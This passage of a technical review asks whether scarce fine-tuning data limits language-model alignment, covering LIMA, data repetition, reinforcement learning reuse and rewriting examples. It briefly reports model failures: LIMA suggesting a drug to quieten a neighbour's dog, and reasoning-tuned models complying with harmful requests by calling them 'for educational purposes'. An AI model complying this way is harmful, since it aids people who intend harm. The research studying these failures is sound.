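Their most damaging result for LIMA concerns the judges. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K. On GSM8K's test questions, the LIMA-tuned copy got 14.7% right and the other got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's own judging prompt, preferred the LIMA-tuned copy's answers 84.4% of the time. On the multi-step questions, it did favour the more accurate model. But a preference score can level off, or even be higher for the less accurate model, while differences in accuracy remain. Because both copies had 1,000 examples, this comparison shows that the kind of data matters but doesn't test the effect of the amount.

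A 2026 reply to such critics blames the dispute on the lack of a precise definition of the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. For a task *T*, a target score *δ* and a pretrained model with parameters *θ*, this is

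$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples, or a small set of changes to the parameters. The hypothesis then claims that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. They found that programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, could adapt models to perform strongly on some tasks.

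This makes the hypothesis precise, but it doesn't settle the third premise. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program, not what it took to find it. A developer might need 100,000 examples to discover the right 151 kilobytes of parameter changes. Alignment would then be superficial in their sense, but a shortage of examples would still limit it. They also found that when a model had only been pretrained, reaching the best scores could require programs of megabytes or even gigabytes.

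### Instructions, conversations and refusals

Mathematical accuracy is a skill, so a power law for it doesn't establish one for alignment. There is less evidence on alignment itself, and it varies by behaviour.

IFEval is the usual test of whether a model follows exact constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned models on two general instruction sets, of 5,000 and 15,000 examples. IFEval scores rose with the number of examples, though less regularly than scores in mathematics or coding. This supports the third premise, but only up to 15,000 examples.

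Work on FLAN, the large collection of academic tasks, examined the variety of tasks instead. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced the first FLAN model, found that training on more groups of tasks improved performance on unseen tasks. *The Flan Collection* (2023) tested this on a larger scale, using models of five sizes and from 8 tasks to the full set. On tasks left out of training, each doubling of the number of training tasks, up to 1,836, raised scores by roughly the same number of points. On tasks included in training, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly.

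These experiments counted tasks, so they are evidence that covering more tasks helps, not that adding examples of the same task would. They also used academic exercises rather than users' requests. *The Flan Collection* cautions against expecting further returns beyond 1,800 tasks without attention to the diversity and quality of the tasks.

LIMA shows that a few examples can be enough to teach a model a missing behaviour. Its 1,000 training examples included no conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten test chats. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained it, it failed in 1 of 46. Ten chats are a small test and reveal little about conversations that run for hours, but thousands more single answers probably wouldn't have produced the same improvement.

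Refusals were harder for LIMA, whose training set had 13 examples of declining a harmful request. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, yet recommended a drug when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet. It tended to fail when users left their bad intentions implicit, which they can do in many ways.

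An and colleagues mixed up to 500 safety examples into LIMA's data and again trained on the responses alone. The resulting models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on full pairs, and wrongly refused harmless ones at about the same rate. The refusals in the training data explained which policy the request would break, so the models could learn what to decline from the responses alone. Developers may therefore be able to teach refusals without first collecting many dangerous requests.

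None of these experiments tests honesty directly. An and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the factuality of answers, and models trained with and without requests scored similarly. But a model can score well for factuality and still answer confidently whenever it doesn't know something. We therefore can't tell from these experiments even roughly how many examples a model needs to learn honesty.

### What matters besides the number

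*Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes two properties to look for in new examples if more of the same adds little. These are coverage and depth, where depth is how much a model learns from an individual example.

To measure coverage, the researchers mapped instructions in two dimensions by similarity of meaning, divided the map into a 500-by-500 grid, and counted the occupied cells. To measure depth, they multiplied the drop in loss per token that tuning produced on each example by the number of skills the example required, then ranked the result against those of its neighbours on the map. They then drew 36 sets of 20,000 examples from a pool of 2 million, varying coverage and depth separately, and tuned a model on each set. Coverage and depth together explained over 70% of the variation in loss on held-out examples.

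Their theory also offers an explanation for LIMA's plateau. They argue that when examples are close in meaning, a model learns most of what it can from the single most informative one. If so, another thousand answers about sorting a list in Python would add almost nothing.

Every set in this experiment had 20,000 examples, so the experiment can't show how much size matters compared with coverage and depth. It also relies on loss, which measures how well a model predicts other people's answers and can be misleading. LIMA found that as training went on, its model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers while the quality of its own answers improved.

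In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the tuning set. They tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on reasoning examples from a large collection of mixed quality, then on twice as many from the same collection. Separately, they tuned it on only the examples with answers over 4,096 tokens, then enlarged that set by 0.4% with carefully curated examples.

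| Tuning data | Maths | Science | Code | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality | 28.38 | 35.22 | 10.16 | 57.61 | 32.84 |
| Twice as much mixed quality | 23.46 | 39.65 | 11.75 | 57.10 | 32.99 |
| Long answers only | 60.95 | 47.29 | 22.54 | 39.87 | 42.66 |
| Long answers plus 0.4% curated | 61.61 | 45.78 | 22.53 | 42.23 | 43.04 |

Doubling the mixed data barely changed the average score and cut the mathematics score by 4.92 points. Akter and colleagues rightly present this as a warning against scaling up blindly, although the science score improved by more than 4 points. The 0.4% addition raised the average by 0.38 points, mostly because of gains on IFEval, while the science score fell by 1.51 points. Each row appears to come from a single trained model, so changes this small could be noise.

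The paper's headline findings leave out the biggest difference in the table. Keeping only the long answers more than doubled the mathematics score but cut the IFEval score by almost 18 points. The data that was better for reasoning was much worse for following exact instructions, so a recipe that works for one may not work for the other. Even for reasoning, researchers disagree about length. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that some studies find longer chains of thought make better training data, while another finds that accuracy peaks at a medium length and then declines.

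Other researchers have tried to pick the useful examples from a large set. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) puts each example into the prompt as a demonstration and measures how much easier related requests become for the model. It then keeps the most helpful 10%, skipping near-copies. With two base models and two data sets, a judge preferred the models trained on these subsets to those trained on the full sets. The subset-trained models also won all four comparisons on MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations.

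Mathematics was the clearest exception. On GSM8K, models trained on all of WizardLM, a set of deliberately complicated instructions, beat those trained on any of the 10% subsets that Han and Huang tried. This fits Raghavendra and colleagues' results, in which models needed few examples to be judged helpful but improved at mathematics with more.

A much cruder measure may do a good deal of the work. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026), the researchers compared four measures:

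- the length of the example
- the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt
- how rare the words in the response are
- how close the response is to the prompt in meaning

For each measure, they sorted a data set from low to high, split it into three parts with equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each part. This took 48 training runs across two models and two data sets. The ratio of response to prompt predicted usefulness most reliably. Closeness in meaning also looked promising, but much of its apparent effect disappeared once they removed the examples with a high ratio.

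The result makes sense because only the response counts toward the loss, so an example with a long prompt and a one-letter answer takes up training time but teaches the model very little. The evidence is still preliminary. Necula and colleagues ran each experiment once, on a tenth of the data, and although the differences in loss were clear, a judge's scores for the models' answers overlapped heavily. They also warn that the measure undervalues short, correct answers. A developer who filtered by it would discard the examples that teach a model to reply in one word when asked.

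### Which gains a shortage could hold back

A data shortage is least likely to limit general helpfulness as judges perceive it. A model gains most of this helpfulness from about 1,000 good answers, and the web has tens of millions of instruction-answer pairs. The third premise is therefore false if it is about this kind of gain.

A shortage is more plausible for behaviours that depend on coverage, such as obeying unusual combinations of constraints or recognising a harmful request that the user has disguised. A developer could have far more data than it needs overall and still lack examples of these situations. The number of examples needed can be small, as LIMA's 30 dialogues show, but somebody has to identify the gap and find or write examples to fill it.

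The strongest case for needing ever more examples comes from mathematics and coding. A shortage could slow progress there, but it would mostly affect models' skills rather than their alignment.

The studies in favour of small sets are also less reassuring about scarcity because training on little data worked when the researchers had a lot to choose from. Zhou and colleagues chose their 400 Stack Exchange examples from a vast archive, Wu and colleagues drew theirs from a pool of 2 million, and Han and Huang discarded nine examples for every one they kept. A developer who keeps the best tenth of a million programming answers still has 100,000. But if the web offers only 200 good examples of turning down a disguised request, the best tenth is 20, and choosing more carefully won't produce any more.

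## Repeating the same examples

If the stock of examples can't grow, developers can still train on it more than once, and many already do. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) notes that Olmo 3's developers tuned a model for two epochs on more than 2 million examples, and that DeepSeek tuned its R1 reasoning model for two or three epochs. Today's models therefore already have some of the gain from repetition, and the claim depends on how much more repetition could add.

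Research on repetition mixes two questions. Suppose a developer has 1,600 examples and enough compute for 51,200 training steps, with one example per step, so it can go through the set 32 times. The first question is whether training once on each of 51,200 different examples would have produced a better model. The second is how much the later passes help when the developer has only 1,600 examples. Only the second question applies to a developer who has run out of data, but most of the striking results are about the first.

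### What repeated text is worth in pretraining

The best-known measurements come from pretraining. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on web text, with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters and for up to 1,500 epochs. They then fitted a formula that converts repeated text into the amount of new text that would have been worth as much:

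$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and *D′* is the effective amount of data. The constant *R\** sets how fast repeats lose their value. It was about 15 in the experiments, so each repeat is worth about 6.5% less than the one before.

If a developer with 1 billion unique tokens trains on them for four epochs, the data is repeated three times, and the effective data is $1 + 15(1 - e^{-3/15})$, or about 3.72 billion tokens. The three repeats add 2.72 billion, which is 91% of what 3 billion new tokens would have added. Forty epochs give $1 + 15(1 - e^{-39/15})$, or about 14.9 billion, and the fortieth epoch adds less than 0.08 billion. As the number of repeats *R* grows, the total approaches 16 billion.

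| Epochs | Tokens processed | Worth in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 4 | 4 billion | 3.72 billion |
| 16 | 16 billion | 10.5 billion |
| 40 | 40 billion | 14.9 billion |
| No limit | No limit | 16 billion |

Epoch AI assumes that repetition can multiply the stock of web text by up to five, which corresponds to between five and six epochs under this formula.

The common advice that repeating data for four epochs does almost no harm also comes from these experiments. With a fixed computing budget, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that saw 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. To study what happens when data runs out, Muennighoff and colleagues fixed the data at 100 million unique tokens, about what remains of one web corpus for Basque or Punjabi after filtering, and varied the size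 of the model and the number of epochs. The best combination cut the loss by more than half compared with a single epoch on a model of the usual size for that much text. A single epoch evidently leaves a lot unlearned in a small data set, but the best result took about 7,000 times as much computing.

In the formula, *D′* never falls as *R* rises, so repetition can become useless but can't do harm. In the experiments, repetition did harm some models, including ones trained for 44 epochs. They got worse partway through training, and their final loss was much higher than the formula predicted. The table's figure for 40 epochs is therefore best read as what a developer could hope for if repetition does no harm.

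### Smaller sets and larger models

The formula also uses the same *R\** for every data set, regardless of size. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*. They studied linear regression, a much simpler problem than language modelling, where they could prove how repetition behaves. Early epochs were worth almost as much as new data, and the number of useful epochs grew with the size of the data set. Under one set of assumptions it grew with the logarithm of the number of examples, and under another it grew faster, as a power of that number. The logarithmic result depends partly on keeping the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) constant, which developers usually don't do. But Yan and colleagues also pretrained language models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens and found the same logarithmic pattern. This makes repetition less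 useful in a shortage, because smaller data sets can be repeated fewer times before the benefit fades.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens directly instead of inferring it from a fitted formula. For each model size, they trained models for one epoch on different amounts of text to find the loss each amount gives. If a model trained for four epochs on 1 billion tokens reaches the same loss as one trained for one epoch on 3.4 billion, its 3 billion repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as 2.4 billion new ones would have, so each is worth 0.8 of a new token.

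Tokens in a second epoch were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of new ones. The average value of all repeats then fell to one half after a number of epochs that depended on how much the model trained for its size:

$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

where *D* is the total number of training tokens, repeats included, and *N* is the number of parameters. This comes to roughly five epochs at the usual 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

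Larger models did best with fewer repeats of a fixed data set. With the unique text held constant, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Chai and Xiong also compared many of their repeated runs with a single epoch on the same text, and about a quarter of those runs did worse than the single epoch. These models are small by commercial standards, and the main set of experiments stopped at 361 million parameters. If the trend continues, developers who train larger models on the same text should plan on fewer repeats.

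The timing of repeats matters too. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics problems and solutions, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary web text. With 0.05 billion tokens of web text, accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 epochs. With 0.8 billion, it peaked after about 175, far beyond the usual limit of four. Zuo and colleagues think the web text delays overfitting by giving the model time to forget each problem before seeing it again. In a separate measurement, a model's familiarity with text it had seen faded after another 1 to 5 billion tokens.

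Web text also adds variety, and in what they call preliminary work, they found that even the smallest amount helped far more than the extra spacing could explain. But spacing does seem to matter by itself, because Chai and Xiong got worse results when they repeated each portion of text several times in a row than when they spread the same repeats across training.

An instruction-tuning set may contain only a few million tokens, so a model sees each example again long before it would forget it by this measure. Based on the pretraining evidence, repeating the examples many times should be a bad idea.

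### Four hundred examples, 128 times each

Kopiczko and colleagues found the opposite. They started from Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, pretrained models without any instruction tuning. Their examples came from Olmo 3's tuning data for reasoning and covered mathematics, coding, precise instruction following and general conversation. Each response included a long chain of thought that a stronger model had written, so the training was distillation. They dropped examples longer than 10,000 tokens and drew nine sets, from 200 examples to 51,200, each twice the size of the previous set and containing all of it.

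They then trained a separate model for each combination of set size and number of epochs, from 1 to 256, up to 51,200 steps. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table gives average accuracy for the runs that used the full 51,200 steps. The last column shows how much of its training data Olmo3-7B had memorised, measured as the share of response tokens for which its top prediction was correct.

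| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Memorised by Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% | 34.4% | 18.7% | 100% |
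| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

Olmo3-7B reached 39% when trained for 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, compared with 17% when trained for one epoch on 51,200. Even 400 examples were enough to reach 38%. The choice of learning rate can't explain this gap, because the team used the rate that worked best in the single-epoch run for every run.

Pretraining results would have predicted a disaster. Chai and Xiong also fitted a formula for the loss that repetition adds compared with new data, measured in bits per byte of text:

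$$\Delta L = 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)\,N}{U}$$

where *R* is now the number of epochs. Four hundred examples of at most 10,000 tokens contain at most 4 million tokens, and the model has 7 billion parameters. For 128 epochs the formula gives a penalty of more than 10,000 bits per byte, when guessing every byte at random would cost only 8. The number is meaningless because the case lies far outside the range that Chai and Xiong tested, and because their models learned language from nothing while instruction tuning adjusts a model that already knows it. But it does show that nobody should apply a pretraining formula for repetition to instruction tuning.

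### Memorisation as a signal to stop

In these experiments, memorisation depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on the size of the training set. Accuracy improved as memorisation rose, then levelled off when memorisation was nearly complete. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest that developers track memorisation and stop adding epochs when it levels off. This would help developers with few examples, since they wouldn't have to set any aside for testing.

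Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out examples starts to rise. Doing so here would have been a mistake, because accuracy on the reasoning tests went up while the loss rose substantially. LIMA had reported a similar pattern with Stack Exchange answers.

Full memorisation looks like the latest sensible point to stop training, but stopping earlier is sometimes better. Olmo3-7B's accuracy stayed level after that point, whereas Qwen3-8B's peaked with 98% of examples memorised and Qwen3-4B's with 96%. By 128 epochs, Qwen3-4B had lost more than half its peak accuracy. Each doubling of epochs in the table also halves the number of examples, so the decline could come from too few examples as well as too much repetition.

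Kopiczko and colleagues also tested whether repetition reduced Olmo3-7B's general knowledge, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They compared training for many epochs on 200 examples with training for one epoch on larger sets, keeping the number of steps the same. MMLU scores fell in both cases, but they fell less with repetition.

### Better reasoning, or just finished answers?

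Each answer could be up to 30,000 tokens long, and an answer that reached that limit unfinished counted as wrong. Models trained for a single epoch finished 24% of their answers, while those trained for 32 epochs finished about 89%. If these rates apply to the Olmo3-7B runs that scored 17% and 39%, the single-epoch model got about 72% of its finished answers right and the 32-epoch model about 44%. The problems a model manages to finish are probably the easier ones, so these figures don't show that the single-epoch model reasons better. It is still unclear how much of the 22-point gap in scores comes from better reasoning and how much from learning to finish within the limit.

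Another of the team's experiments suggests that the models were learning to stop, or at least learning the form of an answer. The team trained some models on chains of thought that led to correct answers and others on chains that led to wrong ones. After 16 epochs, the models trained on wrong answers scored 29.3% on GPQA, while those trained on correct answers scored 23.4%. The models trained on wrong answers also did slightly better on the 2024 AIME problems, but slightly worse on the 2025 ones. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, which may be more instructive. But if the models were mainly learning mathematics from the examples, training on mistakes should have made them worse.

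The number of endings the model sees can't fully explain this, though, because a run with 51,200 steps shows it 51,200 endings whether they come from different examples or from the same 1,600. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the explanation as an open problem.

The size of the effect on alignment is hard to guess. An ordinary chat answer is a few hundred tokens long, and models learn to end one from very little data, so repetition may help much less there. The training set did include examples of precise instruction following, but every test of the models' gains measured reasoning.

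### When the set can't grow

The main comparison answers the budget question, because the single-epoch run had 51,200 examples to draw on. Another experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues is relevant to running out of data, although they present it as a test of how good the source of the examples needs to be. They trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions written by a version of Qwen3-8B, with budgets of 6,400 and 25,600 steps. They used several sets of examples with both budgets, so the results show the effect of training on the same examples for four times as many epochs.

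| Examples | Accuracy with the smaller budget | Accuracy with the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 10.6% (1 epoch) | 24.1% (4 epochs) |
| 3,200 | 17.3% (2 epochs) | 33.3% (8 epochs) |
| 1,600 | 22.1% (4 epochs) | 35.5% (16 epochs) |
| 800 | 25.4% (8 epochs) | 30.1% (32 epochs) |

A developer with 1,600 examples who had stopped after 4 epochs would gain another 13 points by continuing to 16. One with 800 examples would gain fewer than 5 points by going from 8 epochs to 32. By then, adding new examples helps more than repeating old ones, since 3,200 examples with 8 epochs beat 800 examples with 32 for the same amount of training. Repetition therefore helps a lot for the first dozen or so epochs and not much after that, at least for this model and this kind of data.

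Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* and included tests closer to alignment. They tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics problems with long chains of thought in three runs of 640 steps each. The first run used about 20,000 examples once, the second used 2,500 examples eight times, and the third used all 20,000 eight times, with eight times as many examples per step. The tests included IFEval, which, as before, tests exact constraints, and HaluEval, which tests truthfulness.

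| Training | Examples processed, with repeats | AIME 2024 | IFEval | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.7% | 64.2% | 54.7% |
| 20,000 examples, once | About 20,000 | 48.0% | 59.8% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 examples, eight times | About 20,000 | 61.7% | 63.4% | 72.6% |
| 20,000 examples, eight times | About 164,000 | 66.0% | 68.9% | 72.8% |

When the number of examples processed was equal, repetition clearly won in mathematics, won by less on IFEval, and lost on HaluEval. But both of the runs in that comparison left the model worse at following constraints than it had been before tuning, though repetition did less harm. Only a third run, which processed eight times as many examples as either of the others, improved on the untuned model. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that more varied data still adds value. It probably does, but the experiment can't separate the effect of variety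 from the effect of more training.

They also tracked training on the 20,000-example set through all eight epochs, which is closer to what would happen if new data ran out. The model's IFEval score fell below its starting point after one epoch, then recovered and ended almost 5 points above it. Someone who had tested the model only early on would have concluded that reasoning examples harm instruction following. Not every model recovered. After eight epochs, a smaller Qwen3 model had gained about 2 points on IFEval, but InternLM2.5-20B, from another family, had lost about 4. All the examples were mathematics problems, so these changes are side effects and don't show how a model responds to repeated examples of the behaviour that IFEval tests.

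Ren and colleagues then deliberately tried to overtrain the model. Most scores held steady or kept improving over 16 epochs with a learning rate that shrank over time, but scores fell on most tests, including mathematics, when the learning rate was higher and did not shrink. The number of times a data set can be repeated before scores fall therefore depends on the learning rate.

Training on long chains of thought made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. They would reason that a request was "for educational purposes" and then comply. Their safety dropped much more than that of models trained on the same solutions without the chains of thought, so the drop seems to come more from the kind of response than from the repetition. A training recipe can therefore raise a model's reasoning scores while weakening its refusals, and a developer who measured only reasoning would miss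 the change in refusals.

### Responses that leave steps out

Whether repetition helps can also depend on how the responses are written. Developers sometimes shorten chains of thought to make models cheaper to run. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this on artificial arithmetic problems. Suppose the problem is to start with 3, add 4, and double the result. A full chain of thought is "3 + 4 = 7" and then "7 × 2 = 14". A composed chain puts both operations in one step, "(3 + 4) × 2 = 14". An implicit chain shows only the last operation in each group and its result, so the model has to work out the rest without writing it down.

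Matsutani and colleagues tuned two models with 3 billion parameters on 6,000 examples, for either 1 epoch or 64, and tested them on longer problems than those in training. The extra epochs improved results on composed chains but worsened them on implicit ones. They suggest that a model can't learn the general method from a response that omits half of it, so it may memorise the answers instead. They also trained models for one epoch on 384,000 examples, which took the same number of steps as 64 epochs on 6,000 and gave better results on composed chains.

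Unlike the result from Kopiczko and colleagues, this one favours new examples over repeated ones for the same amount of training. The task is artificial, and the training examples all have 8, 16 or 24 operations, so the result may be weak evidence about ordinary requests. If the explanation is right, though, it could matter for alignment, because many good responses don't include the reasons behind them. A bare refusal doesn't identify which feature of the request made it unacceptable, and a model trained 30 times on the same bare refusals might learn those particular requests and little else. Nobody seems to have tested this.

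### Damage that shows up later

All of these studies test a model as soon as the repetition ends. In practice, developers usually train the model further for another purpose, and companies that adapt a released model add their own tuning. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) studied what happens after this later training.

Sheikh started with Qwen3.5-9B, a pretrained model that could already solve about 95% of the competition mathematics test problems, and trained it on its own correct solutions to other problems. Sheikh trained one copy on 579 solutions, repeated about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions, used once each, for the same number of steps. Since the solutions taught the model nothing new, any later difference had to come from how the training presented them. Both copies still solved about 95% of the test problems.

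Both copies then went through one epoch of ordinary instruction tuning on 8,544 everyday requests with human-written responses. The copy that had seen each solution once still solved 95% of the problems, but the one that had seen them repeatedly fell to 86%. A version of this tuning with three times the learning rate but only 20 updates lowered the second copy's score to 59% and again left the first unharmed.

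The copy that broke had been trained on fewer problems, with more repetition. To separate the two effects, Sheikh trained a third copy on the same 579 problems just as many times, but with a different correct solution each time. This copy never broke, so the damage came from repeating the same text rather than from having few problems. This suggests that a developer with few examples may do better to vary the responses than to repeat them.

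The effect appeared in repeated runs and in other models, but its size varied widely. Under the harsher instruction tuning, repetition increased the accuracy loss by 13 to 61 points. Five updates of reasoning training on 160 examples restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the later tuning had suppressed the ability without erasing it. Mixing original solutions into a gentle version of the later tuning, at about 6% of each batch, prevented the damage entirely. A 9-billion-parameter copy trained on each solution only about three times lost little accuracy even under the harsher tuning.

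A developer who controls all of training can therefore manage the problem, but one who releases a model for others to adapt can't. In Sheikh's experiments, instruction tuning damaged reasoning that the model had learned earlier. For alignment, it would matter more whether refusals or honest answers learned from a few repeated examples survive later training on something else, which the experiments don't cover. They do suggest that anyone who relies on repetition to teach such behaviour should test it again after every later stage of training.

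### Reusing problems in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so a developer who reuses a problem reuses only the request and the way of checking the answer.

Current studies mostly use a method called GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, earning 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and training compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and solves the problem in 4. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. When the problem is repeated, the updated model writes 16 new attempts, so it trains on text that didn't exist the first time. If 12 of these are correct, the average is 0.75, and each wrong attempt is now further from the average than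 each correct one.

Fixed responses lose their value as the model memorises them, and problems can also lose theirs as the model masters them. If all 16 attempts at a problem are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every attempt matches the average and the model learns nothing. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) shows that the strength of the learning signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the model's probability of solving the problem. The signal peaks when the model succeeds half the time and disappears when it always succeeds or always fails.

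Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested how many times training problems can be reused before the results suffer. They trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on mathematics problems and, in one set of experiments, held the total amount of training fixed while reducing the number of different problems. Using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference to the results, but at 100 uses the models showed clear signs of overfitting.

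A developer with a twenty-fifth of the problems could therefore do about as well for the same amount of training. But because this comparison holds the amount of training fixed, it doesn't show how much a developer with a fixed set of problems would gain by using each one more than 25 times, or whether a developer with more problems could do better by training for longer.

Tan and colleagues mention an extreme case in which Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) used a single training example. This is less strange than it would be in instruction tuning, because one problem provides new attempts to learn from at each step for as long as the model sometimes fails it. The model must mostly be learning to use abilities it already has better, since one problem contains very little information about anything else.

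Reusing problems more selectively can speed up early training, but the advantage may not last. Baroian and Berger kept a store of problems that the model currently solved between 25% and 75% of the time and filled up to three-quarters of each batch from it. A problem had to wait 10 steps before it could return and could come back at most 15 times. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B both improved faster at first than under ordinary training, but then levelled off, and ordinary training caught up. Baroian and Berger think this happened because their settings made them reuse problems too aggressively. They may be right, but the only setting they tried to tune was the waiting time, and they did so on Qwen2.5-Math, whose results they came to distrust because they didn't carry over to other models.

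The larger limitation for alignment is that the gains barely carry over to other subjects. Tan and colleagues' models improved on mathematics tests they hadn't seen, from school problems to competitions, but they improved only marginally at coding and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. If training on mathematics does so little for logic puzzles, there is no reason to expect it to teach a model to refuse a disguised harmful request. A developer would need to reuse examples of such requests and have some way to grade the answers, and no program can check a refusal as reliably as it can check arithmetic.

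## Rewriting existing examples and documents into new training pairs

In Sheikh's experiments, training repeatedly on the same solution to each problem left a model's skill fragile, while training on a different correct solution each time did not. A developer with few examples therefore has a reason to change the text between training passes. Rewriting turns an existing example or document into a new training pair whose content still comes from the source. The developer can repair a poor response, write a new answer to an old request, or write a request for a document that lacks one.

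Suppose a developer has an article about descaling a kettle. Making one training pair from it and training on that pair ten times is repetition. Having a model turn different parts of the article into ten questions and answers is rewriting. If the model instead makes up questions about kettles and answers them without the article, the result is model-generated data. In practice, rewriting and generation overlap, because a model that rewrites an article may add things the article doesn't contain.

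### New answers to old requests

Repairing existing text changes it less than other kinds of rewriting do. For example, Yue and colleagues had models fill in the explanations missing from exam solutions on the web. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), as described by Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, similarly edits the responses in existing instruction sets to add relevant information and meet criteria people set in advance.

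A developer can also keep only the request and get a new answer. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, tried this with Magpie, a set of requests and answers written by Llama 3 70B. They tuned Llama 3 8B on 100,000 Magpie pairs, and then on Magpie requests with new answers from GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model. The average score rose from 24.2 to 30.0 across AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench, two scores from IFEval, and Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests. Most of the increase came from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers. The share of IFEval requests in which the model met every constraint rose only from 33.8% to 36.8%.

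The team also drew 100,000 requests from older instruction sets and had GPT-4o-mini answer them. The model trained on these new answers averaged 31.3, while no model trained on an older set with its original answers scored above 23.1. Requests are evidently still useful after a model has been trained on one answer to them. But this is distillation, so the gain partly reflects how much better GPT-4o-mini is than the models that wrote the earlier answers. A developer whose own model is already the best available shouldn't expect as large a gain.

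The choice of requests matters too. Nguyen and colleagues took 12,800 requests from each of several sets and replaced the answers with new ones from Llama 2 70B Chat, so that only the requests differed. They then tuned a small model on each set. Requests that people had typed to ChatGPT worked better than any that models had written. Using only shorter human requests, to match the average length of the model-written ones, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Requests adapted from academic tasks did poorly, possibly because the tasks are repetitive.

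### Instruction backtranslation

The largest change is to start from a document that answers no particular request. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) adapted a method from machine translation. To get more French-English pairs, researchers have a model translate human-written English sentences into French. A French-to-English translator trained on these pairs still learns to write from human English. Li and colleagues similarly treated a web text as the response and had a model guess the request.

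They began with LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model, and proceeded as follows:

1. They took 3,200 highly rated pairs from OpenAssistant as a seed set. They trained one copy of LLaMA on these in the usual direction, from request to response, and another in reverse, to maximise $\log \Pr(x \mid y)$, the probability of the request given the response.
2. They cut English web pages into self-contained segments, each consisting of the text under a heading, and removed duplicates and obvious junk. They used 502,133 segments.
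3. The reversed model wrote a request for each segment.
4. The ordinary copy rated every request-and-segment pair out of 5, and the team kept those that scored at least 4.5.
5. They trained LLaMA again on the seed pairs plus the kept ones. This better model rated all the candidates afresh, and the team trained a final model on its selection.

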